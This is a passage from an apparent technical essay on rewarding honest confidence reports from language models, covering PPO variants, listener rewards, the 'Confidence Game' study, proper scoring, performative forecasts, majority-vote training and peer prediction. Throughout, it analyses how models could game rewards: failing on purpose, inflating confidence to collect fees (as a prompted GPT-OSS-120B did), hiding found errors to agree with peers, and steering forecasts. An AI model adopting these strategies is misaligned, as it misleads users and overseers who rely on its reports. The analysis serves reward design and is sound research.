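However, the loss only trains the reward model to rank high confidence against low confidence, where high is a random number from 7 to 10 and low is a random number from 0 to 3. The numbers from 4 to 6 never appear, and training doesn't establish whether an answer that is right 70% of the time should earn more at 7 or at 10. The reward model therefore gives no particular reason to report 70%.

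The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. A program removes the confidence from the response before the reward model scores it, then adjusts the score r̂ according to

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and Δ is a running average of recent scores. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average response and lowers it for a below-average one.

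Because the formula is linear in s, the best report is always 0 or 1, as with the absolute-error rule. A model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% if its expected score is above average and 0% if it is below. At s = 0, the reward is Δ, whatever the response. If the running average is 1, a decent response that scores 0.4 and gibberish that scores −3 both earn 1 when the model reports no confidence. Deliberate failure can therefore earn as much as an honest attempt that is likely to score below average.

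Such failures did not appear in training. On the same six datasets, Llama 3 8B averaged 66% accuracy with either repair and 64% with ordinary PPO. ECE was 0.26 with PPO-M, 0.21 with PPO-C and 0.30 with ordinary PPO. Scores on two tests of general chat quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But AUROC was 0.57 and 0.58, no better than before, so the repairs lowered the stated confidence without making it more informative about individual answers.

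Discrimination did improve in a related experiment. Leng and colleagues started with a version of Mistral 7B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained it further on both the original pairs and the pairs that differ only in confidence. Average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18. In this method, every pair shows the model a confidence that suits the response, whereas PPO can reinforce a low confidence only if the model happens to write one.

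### Rewards based on how a reader responds

Another approach is to reward a response for its effect on the reader. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a speaker model that answers trivia questions and a listener model that accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the key. It trains the speaker to prefer responses that lead the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In a test, human listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and accepted right answers as often as before.

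This teaches the speaker to sound unsure when it is probably wrong, but it doesn't teach a precise probability. Let A be the chance that the listener accepts the answer and p the speaker's belief that it is right. If the speaker earns 1 point whenever the listener makes the right decision, its expected reward is

pA + (1 − p)(1 − A) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A

If a reward gives one point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, a speaker that is more than 50% sure of its answer earns the most by sounding as convincing as possible. It should therefore sound as convincing when it is 60% sure as when it is 99% sure. Below 50%, it should sound as doubtful as possible. This reward also makes deliberate failure attractive, because an obviously wrong answer that the listener rejects earns a full point. To prevent this, the designer has to reward an accepted right answer more than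 a rejected wrong one.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the loss of precision by scoring a probability that the reader reports. The model writes a passage that may include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". A second model, acting as the reader, gives probabilities for the answers to a related question, and the first model's reward depends on how well those probabilities score against the known answer. Readers made better-calibrated forecasts from passages by Llama 2 7B trained this way than from passages by models trained to be factual, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies.

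With a proper score, the model gets the highest expected reward when the reader's forecast equals the model's belief. Whether this also rewards the model for stating its true confidence depends on how the reader interprets the statement. Suppose the reader averages the model's stated confidence with a starting belief of 50%. To produce a forecast of 70%, the model must state 90%. For any belief of 75% or more, it does best by stating 100%, so the reader can't tell those beliefs apart. The model would then mislead a user who takes the number at face value, even though it informs its training reader as well as it can.

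The designer can prevent this by using a reader that takes stated probabilities literally. The reader must also interpret phrases such as "highly likely" as the same probabilities that the model's users would. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* suggests that a model judge can rank such phrases sensibly, but it could still assign them the wrong probabilities.

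| Repair | Does training need known answers? | Best report at a belief of 70% | Truthful optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-M | No | Any high number the reward model happens to prefer | No |
| PPO-C | No | 100% if the model expects an above-average score, otherwise 0% | No |
| Reward for the listener's right decision | Yes | Whatever makes acceptance most likely | No, only above or below 50% |
| Proper score for a reader who takes numbers literally | Yes | 70% | Yes |
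| Proper score for a reader who averages them with 50% | Yes | 90% | Only for the reader's forecast |

Of these repairs, only the one that uses an answer key gives the highest reward to truthful confidence. Many training sets mix questions that have known answers with questions that don't, so a designer can combine the methods. The training program can remove the stated confidence before a preference grader sees the response, as PPO-C does, and apply a proper scoring rule to that confidence only on questions with known answers. This stops the grader from rewarding the stated number, although an assertive tone in the rest of the response can still earn approval.

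If the grader has to see the confidence, the designer can estimate how much the bias will distort it. Suppose the grader adds b times the stated confidence to a reward of one point for a right answer plus the Brier score with weight w. A model with belief p then maximizes its expected reward by stating p + b/(2w), up to a maximum of 100%. With b = 0.2 and w = 1, a model with a belief of 60% reports 70%. Raising w to 4 would reduce the report to 62.5%, but on questions the model is likely to get wrong, it would also earn more by failing deliberately than by trying. Reducing b, by hiding the confidence or retraining the grader, is therefore safer than raising w.

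## Account for users who act on the report

Users often decide whether to rely on an answer based on its stated confidence. Overstating confidence can therefore increase the developer's reward if that reward depends on the user's decision. This happens when the product earns a fee per task, or when training counts accepted answers as successes. Users also find out whether the model was right only if they rely on it, so no failure is recorded when they decline. In the reputation model described earlier, by contrast, the evaluator saw every outcome.

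### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation as two rounds between a user and an AI agent. Each round works as follows, with numbers from the paper's experiments.

1. The agent receives an easy task, on which it has an 85% chance of success, or a hard one, on which it has a 15% chance. It knows which it has. A high-ability agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time and a low-ability agent 20% of the time.
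2. The agent reports a confidence of 85% or 15%. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees.
3. The user either pays a fee of 0.10 to delegate the task or does it alone, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50. A completed task is worth 1.
4. If the user delegates, they see whether the agent succeeded. They then update their beliefs about its honesty and its ability.

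The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. A user who does the task alone ends up with 0.50, so delegating is better only if the chance of success is above 60%. With an honest agent, the user would delegate every easy task and no hard ones.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium if their reports affect their pay. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. The user then takes a high report to mean an easy task and, because 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, blames any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report 85%, collect the fee and probably fail, without losing any trust. Every strategic agent would do this, so the user's expectation would be wrong.

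In the second round, strategic agents have no future fees to protect, so they report high confidence on every task. The user still delegates if enough of the high reports come from easy tasks, which depends on what happened in the first round. Suppose the user starts out believing that the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 70% chance of having high ability, and knows that strategic agents always report 85%. The user then estimates that a task with a high report has a 69% chance of success, and delegates. After a success, the estimate for the next task with a high report rises to 73%. After a failure, it falls to 55%, and the user stops delegating.

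### When the agent inflates its confidence

In the first round, a strategic agent weighs the current fee against the next one. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − δ the weight it puts on the second. With the beliefs above, a failure costs the agent the second fee, while a success or a low report preserves it. On a hard task, measured in fees,

- reporting 15% earns 1 − δ
- reporting 85% earns δ + 0.15(1 − δ)

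The high report earns more than the truthful one when δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ > 0.46. At δ = 0.65, the high report earns 0.70 of a fee and the truthful one earns 0.35, so the agent inflates every time. At δ = 0.25, the high report earns 0.36 and the truthful one earns 0.75, so the agent reports truthfully.

A more patient agent still inflates its confidence some of the time. If it were always honest, failures would look like bad luck again, and the user would keep delegating after them, which would make inflating worthwhile. With the same beliefs, Arghal and colleagues' formulas imply that the agent reports high confidence on 47% of hard tasks. At that rate, a failure leaves the user indifferent between delegating again and stopping. If δ = 0.25, the user delegates again after 61% of failures, and either report then earns the agent 0.75 of a fee.

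The next table shows how often a strategic agent reports high confidence on a hard task when the user believes there is a 70% chance that the agent has high ability.

| User's belief that the agent is honest | δ below 0.46 | δ above 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 100% |
| 50% | 47% | 100% |
| 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

From 50% upward, more trust leads to more inflation, because the user more readily excuses a failure. At 90%, a failure doesn't end the user's trust, so even a very patient agent always inflates. The rate is also high at 30%, but this is because if strategic agents inflated less often there, more of the low reports would come from them, and the user would stop trusting agents that report low confidence.

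For a small range of other beliefs, the user would stop delegating even after a success. In that range, full inflation requires the first fee to matter more than the second, so the threshold for δ is 0.5.

Strategic agents can under-report, giving low confidence on easy tasks, only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents make a high report a better sign of an easy task, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting requires the user to think the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. In equilibria with under-reporting, strategic agents also report high confidence on some hard tasks, so under-reporting never occurs without inflation.

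### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B play the agent. The prompt explained the rules, described the user's beliefs and stated the model's true chance of success on the task. Across 4,000 trials covering 100 combinations of beliefs and δ, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones.

The model had access to its chance of success, so the false reports were not errors of estimation. But the prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximize its fees. Because the incentive came from the prompt and not from training, the experiment shows that a model can act on such an incentive when the prompt describes it, but not that training on fees would produce the same behavior. The share of hard tasks reported with high confidence also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five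 versions.

The model inflated its reports less than the theory predicts. In 16 combinations where the only equilibrium was to inflate every time, it did so 72% of the time. It may have held back because it misjudged how the user would respond. In the payoffs it wrote down before choosing, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68% on average in cases where delegation was certain. It also expected a failure to damage its reputation in cases where the user would have forgiven the failure.

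In a second experiment, the model judged its own chance of success on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers compared its answers when asked plainly with its answers when asked the same thing inside the game, using 1,088 pairs of answers covering 478 questions.

| Measure | Plain question | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
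| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers given at 90% confidence or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The reports also became worse at separating safer answers from riskier ones, because 56% of those in the game were exactly 100%. This is stronger evidence of distorted reporting than the wider gap.

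### Why skepticism recovers so little

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the reports in the first experiment would harm a user. They compared this harm with the gain from delegating to an honest agent instead of doing every task alone. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of that gain. A user who knew exactly how often the agent inflated its reports would still suffer 71% of this loss.

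A simplified example shows why. Suppose a strategic agent receives 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and reports high confidence on all the easy tasks and 28 of the hard ones. Delegating an easy task gains the user 0.25 on average, and delegating a hard one loses 0.45. A trusting user delegates all 78 tasks, gaining 12.5 on the easy ones and losing 12.6 on the hard ones. A skeptical user works out that the agent succeeds at slightly less than 60% of these tasks, and delegates none of them. This avoids the net loss of 0.1, but with an honest agent the user would have gained 12.5. Skepticism can't recover that gain because the user can't tell from the reports which 50 of the 78 tasks are easy.

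The 68% figure depends partly on the assumption that strategic agents always inflate their second-round reports, because the experiment measured only first-round reports. About two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs in the second round. More capable agents do less damage, because more of their tasks are easy. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would still be better off without them unless at least 64% had high ability.

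### Combining a proper score with a reward for being used

The agent in the game receives no score for accuracy. A proper score penalizes false reports, but the agent still gains from being used. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyzed experts who care which decision their forecast leads to, and designed scores that compensate them for decisions they dislike. The designer has to know how much the expert values each decision to use such a score.

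*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes what happens without compensation. In its main example, a model receives the Brier score plus 0.09 whenever the user approves its proposed action, and the user benefits from approving if the chance of success is above 40%. Suppose the user approves every report of 40% or more. A model that believes the chance is 20% then gains by reporting 40%, because the false report lowers its expected Brier score by only 0.2² = 0.04, which is less than the 0.09 it receives for approval. The model gains from exaggerating in this way whenever its belief is between 10% and 40%.

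The user can correct for this by requiring a report of at least 70%. At a belief of 40%, the penalty for reporting 70% is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the value of approval. Models therefore do better by reporting at least 70% only if their belief is above 40%. The user approves the right actions, but a report of 70% can now mean any belief from 40% to 70%. This would mislead someone who uses the number to decide how carefully to supervise the action.

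Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitable bar exists for every strictly proper score, as long as the value of approval is not too large. They also prove that an approval probability that rises linearly with the reported confidence cannot perfectly separate good actions from bad ones. A rule that does separate them perfectly rewards some false reports more than truthful ones, so a user who wants perfect approvals has to accept some distorted confidence reports.

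Setting the right bar requires knowing how much the model gains from approval relative to its accuracy score. It is simpler not to reward approval at all. The reward for a confidence report should exclude fees, acceptance rates, session length and other measures of use. A team choosing between trained versions of a model should exclude these measures too.

### When only the chosen option gets a score

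A report can distort its own score by changing what the user does, even if the model gains nothing from being used. Suppose a coding assistant states the probability that each of two fixes will work, and a developer tries the fix with the higher probability. The assistant estimates that fix A has a 60% chance of working and fix B a 10% chance. If it reports these probabilities, the developer tries A, and the expected Brier score is −0.24. If it instead reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the developer tries B, and the expected score is −0.09. The assistant scores higher by steering the developer to a fix that will probably fail, because that failure is easier to predict. The false report about A doesn't lower its score, because nobody tries A.

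Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that it persists when experts are paid only for improving on an earlier forecast. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The earlier forecast gives solar a 67% chance and wind 40%. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. By claiming instead that wind has no chance, the expert gets the company to choose solar and earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

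Randomizing the decision restores the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose the developer tries the fix reported as more promising 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides each score by the probability of trying that fix. Each fix then contributes its full expected score, regardless of which one was reported as more promising.

| Report for A and B | Expected score if the developer always tries the favorite | Expected score with randomizing |
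|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% (honest) | −0.24 | −0.24 − 0.09 = −0.33 |
| 0% and 10% | −0.09 | −0.60 − 0.09 = −0.69 |

Chen and colleagues prove that rewards can give an incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision maker has some chance of choosing each one. In the example, trying B, the worse fix, 10% of the time lowers the developer's chance of a working fix from 60% to 55%. Trying it only 1% of the time would reduce the loss to half a percentage point, but the scores from those rare trials would become very large. If B worked after a report of 10%, the penalty of 0.81 would count as 8.1 with a 10% chance of trying B and as 81 with a 1% chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses.

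If the developer needs only a choice, the assistant can recommend one fix and earn a point if it works. Recommending A earns an expected 0.6 points and recommending B earns 0.1, so the developer can always follow the advice. Chen and colleagues show that this approach works for anyone who wants to maximize expected value, among others. But the developer doesn't learn from the recommendation how likely the fix is to work.

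### Check a random sample of declined tasks

The same problem arises when users choose between using an answer and declining it. Suppose they accept answers with a stated confidence of at least 60%, and training applies the RLCR reward only to accepted answers, with 0 for declined ones. A model that believes its answer has a 50% chance of being correct gets 0 if it reports 50%, but an expected 0.25 − 0.1² = 0.24 if it reports 60%. The model gains by reporting 60% whenever its belief is between 30% and 60%. The distortion reverses if training uses the Brier score alone, because an accepted answer can then never score above 0. The model does best by keeping its reported confidence below 60% unless it is certain.

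The designer can correct this by checking a random 10% of declined answers and multiplying the rewards for those checked by ten. An honest report of 50% then earns an expected 0.1 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 from reporting 60%. Without the multiplication, the honest report would earn an expected 0.025.

Checking an answer doesn't require anyone to rely on it, so this method usually has smaller drawbacks than randomizing users' decisions, though it still takes work and the multiplied rewards add noise to training. The checks also show how often low-confidence answers are right, which can't be learned from records of accepted tasks alone. The sample has to be random because checking only the declined answers that look promising would make low-confidence answers appear more accurate than they are.

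### When the report changes the event

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts by changing what people do, whereas stating a confidence in a finished answer can't change whether that answer is right. For example, a user who reads that a software update has a 60% chance of working may test it more carefully and so raise that chance. Most work on proper scores assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

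Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Readers withdraw money if a run seems likely, so a forecast of p changes the probability of a run to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%, but none of these is the best report under the Brier score.

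| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The report with the lowest expected penalty is 100%, which is inaccurate and makes a run almost certain. The expected Brier penalty is smallest for predictable events, so the AI gains by making the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score can favor an inaccurate forecast in this way, even when only one accurate forecast exists. For events with two outcomes, a designer can choose a score that brings the best-scoring report as close to an accurate one as desired, if the forecast's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no score can guarantee this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scores can reward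 manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

The choice of training data can also remove the incentive. If a model trains on questions about past events, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes. If it has to learn from live forecasts, the designer can record the outcomes and treat them as fixed labels when training the next version, so that the model isn't rewarded for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining this way leads to accurate forecasts.

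More than one forecast can be accurate, though, and which one the model reaches depends on where retraining starts. In the bank example, retraining settles at 10% if it starts from a forecast below 60%, and at 90% if it starts from one above 60%. Both final forecasts are accurate and have the same Brier penalty, but the bank is nine times as likely to suffer a run in the second case.

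## Reward confidence when there is no answer key

A developer who can't check a model's answers can still compare them. If most samples from a model give the same answer, or several models agree on it, that answer is more likely to be right. The developer may therefore be tempted to score the model's stated confidence by how closely it matches the level of agreement.

Suppose 90% of a model's samples name the Sava as the Danube's longest tributary and 10% name the Tisza. For each sample, the program draws a second one at random, records 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, and applies the Brier score to the stated confidence. A "Sava" sample has a 90% chance of a match and a "Tisza" sample has a 10% chance, so those are the confidence levels that earn the best expected scores. The Brier score is strictly proper, but here it is applied to agreement instead of correctness, so the model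 learns to state 90% confidence in the wrong answer, the Sava, and 10% in the right one, the Tisza. A calibration test based on agreement would not detect this error.

A majority vote makes this worse. If the program treats the most common of eight answers as the truth, "Sava" wins more than 99% of the time, and the confidence that earns the highest reward is close to 100%. Confidence trained on votes can be too high on average but not too low. The right answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so the share of samples that match the vote is always at least as large as the share that are right.

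### Majority votes improve answers more than confidence

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used votes to reward answers alone. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the same questions it will be tested on, without giving it the correct answers. It samples 64 responses to each question and gives each response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

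The method worked on AIME even though the first votes were right on only 37% of the questions. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up 16.6% of responses. Even when the vote was wrong, most wrong responses differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0, so 92% of the rewards were accurate.

Those rewards would be much less suitable for training confidence. Every response that matches the vote counts as right, so a model that can tell which answer it gives most often earns the most reward by stating 100% confidence in it, even though that answer was right 37% of the time on those questions.

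Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found another reason why wrong votes do little harm to answers. Each update combines many questions, and the errors from different questions push the model in unrelated directions that largely cancel. Flipping 30% of correct rewards at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged, but flipping about the same share by a rule based on response length made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. Errors in confidence training would be more like the length-based errors, because every wrong vote marks a wrong majority answer as right and so raises confidence in common answers.

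Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, rewarding agreement with the majority vote in one run and with an answer key in the other. They tracked the gap between the share of responses that matched the vote and the share that were correct. This gap is close to a calibration error, because a model that gave its chance of matching the vote as its confidence would be overconfident by that amount. The gap grew from 9 to 15 points with votes and stayed at 9 to 10 with the answer key. On MATH-500, the majority answer's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the answer key.

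Longer training can break the link between agreement and accuracy altogether. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is right, and the 2025 paper also observed this in training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) roughly doubled a model's accuracy with majority-vote rewards. But on their largest training set, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps while agreement jumped, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other samples also gave 0, so it received the full reward,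 and a confidence score based on agreement would have trained it to report 100% confidence.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own outputs, including rewards for certainty. These rewards strengthen the preferences a model already has, so they help only if its initial confidence tracks correctness. Small training sets avoided the collapse.

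Later methods make the votes more reliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) weights each vote by the model's confidence, which raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 13.1% relative to recent alternatives. Using those votes to train stated confidence would be circular, because they already depend on the model's confidence. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a paraphrase of it, and stayed stable on three models for which plain voting declined sharply. A paraphrase can expose a mistake caused by wording, but not a false belief that leads to the same answer under both wordings. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates errors caused by having few samples from errors in the answer the model favors overall. It addresses the first kind, because the second generally can't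 be identified without outside information.

### Paying for agreement produces herding

Agreement between different models is better evidence, because each may notice something the others miss. But a reward for agreement gives them a reason to conceal it. Suppose several models review mathematical proofs, 90% of which are valid, and each independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. For a model that finds an error, the probability that the proof is valid falls from 90% to

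0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

The model therefore assigns probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.62 to a second reviewer saying "valid". If matching verdicts earn 1 point, reporting the error earns an expected 0.38 points and saying "valid" earns an expected 0.62, so the model scores higher by concealing the error. Reviewers that found no error also say "valid", so all reviewers agree and their verdicts give no information about whether there is an error.

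This is herding, although nobody is judging the reviewers' skill. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreeing with the next buyer would discourage the first from reporting the bad experience.

### Peer prediction

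Miller and colleagues solve this with the *peer-prediction method*, which rewards a report, such as a proof reviewer's, for how well it predicts another report.

1. Each reviewer reports "valid" or "error" without seeing the other verdicts.
2. The program chooses another reviewer as the peer.
3. Using the 90% base rate and the 80% accuracy, the program converts the first reviewer's verdict into a forecast of the peer's. "Error" becomes a 62% chance that the peer says "valid", and "valid" becomes a 78% chance.
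4. The program compares the forecast with the peer's actual verdict and applies a proper score.

The table shows the Brier scores for a reviewer that has found an error, if the peer is honest.

| Report | Forecast that the peer says "valid" | Score if it does | Score if it says "error" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Error" (honest) | 62% | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.237 |
| "Valid" | 78% | −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.265 |

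The reviewer still thinks the peer will probably say "valid", but the forecast for an "error" report already accounts for that. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a reviewer earns less by misreporting when everyone else is honest. This holds for any strictly proper score as long as different findings imply different forecasts. The reviewers don't have to do any calculations, but they must trust the program to do them correctly.

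The same idea can reward a stated probability. If a reviewer states a probability c that the proof is valid, the program can convert it into a forecast of 0.2 + 0.6c that the peer will say "valid". This treats the peer as an answer key that is wrong 20% of the time and corrects for its errors. Under the Brier score, a reviewer who believes the probability is p loses an expected 0.36(p − c)² by stating c instead of p, so honest reporting scores best, though the incentive is only 36% as strong as with a perfect answer key. Each reviewer would still have to give a verdict so that the program could score the others.

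### The Bayesian truth serum

For peer prediction on verdicts, the program has to know the base rate and the reviewers' accuracy. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, which he proposed in 2004, doesn't need either. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted:

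ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. In a large group of honest proof reviewers, those that found an error predict that 38% of verdicts will be "error", and the others predict 22%.

| Proof | Average predicted share of "error" | Actual share of "error" | Score for "error" | Score for "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 24% | 20% | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Flawed | 34% | 80% | 0.85 | −1.17 |

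A reviewer that found an error assigns a 31% chance to the proof being flawed. Its expected reward is 0.69 × (−0.19) + 0.31 × 0.85 = 0.13 if it reports the error and −0.31 if it conceals it. "Error" is still the less likely verdict, but the reviewer has reason to expect more "error" verdicts than the group predicts.

This score can favor a right answer that only a minority gives. Suppose 90% of a group says "Sava" and expects 95% of the group to agree. The 10% who correctly say "Tisza" know that the mistake is common and expect 85% to say "Sava". The average predicted share for "Tisza" is about 6%, and it earns a positive score because its actual share, 10%, is higher. But this works only because the minority knows something the majority doesn't. If the respondents are samples from one model, and every sample correctly predicts the 90–10 split, both answers score 0.

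### When peer prediction fails

Peer prediction also has equilibria in which reports contain no information. If every proof reviewer always says "valid", each scores −0.05, and a reviewer that alone reports an error scores −0.15. Honest reviewers average −0.19, so they would all score higher if they all concealed errors.

How the models behave at the start of training can determine which equilibrium they reach. If they already conceal more than 22% of the errors they find, a peer reports "valid" more than 70% of the time. That is closer to the 78% forecast than to the 62% one, so concealing an error gets a higher reward and training reinforces it. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the peer at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for people to collude, but copies of one model can follow the same policy without colluding.

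Reviewers must also share the program's assumptions. Suppose a reviewer knows that a proof comes from a field where only half of proofs are valid. It finds no error and expects the peer to say "valid" with probability 68%. That is closer to the program's prediction after an error report (62%) than after a "valid" report (78%), so the reviewer does best by reporting an error that it didn't find. Miller and colleagues would let reviewers report such beliefs, preferably before they see the proof. Asking for a probability also avoids this problem, because the formula 0.2 + 0.6c doesn't use the base rate.

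Correlated errors are probably the hardest problem in using this method with language models. The method assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but copies of one model are likely to misread the same step. Suppose the peer sometimes repeats the reviewer's verdict and otherwise judges independently, while the program assumes that it always does. The table shows which reported probability of validity earns the reviewer the best expected score.

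| How often the peer repeats the verdict | Best report after finding an error | Best report after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 97% |
| 10% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% | 18% | 100% |
| Always | 0% | 100% |

Only the first row gives the reviewer's actual beliefs. Even a 10% overlap leads to exaggeration, because the reviewer earns more by predicting that the peer will share its mistakes. Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap, but the models could still have learned the same misconception.

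### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of a peer's answer with and without seeing the answer under review. The score is the difference:

ln P(peer's answer, given this answer) − ln P(peer's answer)

An answer that every model always gives scores 0 because it doesn't help the expert predict anything, so uninformative reports lose their advantage. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models share the same prior, no other equilibrium gives a higher score than the honest one. But the margin can be small. Honest verdicts from the proof reviewers would score only 0.013 on average.

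To test the score as a reward, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers and then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings recovered less. Peer prediction had little effect on the original model, so the experiment shows only that it can repair deception introduced by fine-tuning.

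The researchers also measured how well different scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The table shows the correlations for experts or judges of several sizes.

| Score | 135 million parameters | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency between answers | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Model as judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

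Peer prediction worked best with a small expert and favored wrong answers with the largest one. Qiu and colleagues argue that this happens because a weak expert has to rely on the answer it sees, while a strong one can often predict the peer's answer without it. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

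The method could also fail when several models are deceptive. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still mostly scored higher. These experiments scored answers, so they don't show whether the method would produce calibrated confidence.

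### Use a small answer key

A few known answers can make these methods much safer. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to decide when to stop training on votes. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a small set to choose the expert, because the wrong expert can reverse the reward. *TRUER* (2026) uses a few labels to train a model that checks the majority answer. If the model rejects that answer, it checks the runner-up, and if neither seems reliable, it gives no label.

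To train stated confidence, the designer can use questions with known answers to measure how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. If answers with 90% agreement are right 70% of the time, the designer can train the model to state 70% for them. About 84 checked questions at that level of agreement are enough to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of five points. The model will still be too confident about the Sava, but its confidence will match its accuracy on average for questions like those checked. If the answers are also being trained, the designer has to repeat the check, because rewarding agreement can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

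## Test a trained model for distorted confidence

Even a truthful reward can leave a model with distorted confidence, because training may stop early, the answer key may contain errors, or a preference grader may also see the reported confidence. The designer has to test the finished model on questions it did not see in training, using answers that people have spot-checked separately for each kind of answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, people reviewed 200 automatic grades and agreed with 195 of them. All five mistakes came from the program that graded symbolic mathematics, which got about 10% of its sample wrong by rejecting right answers because of their formatting.

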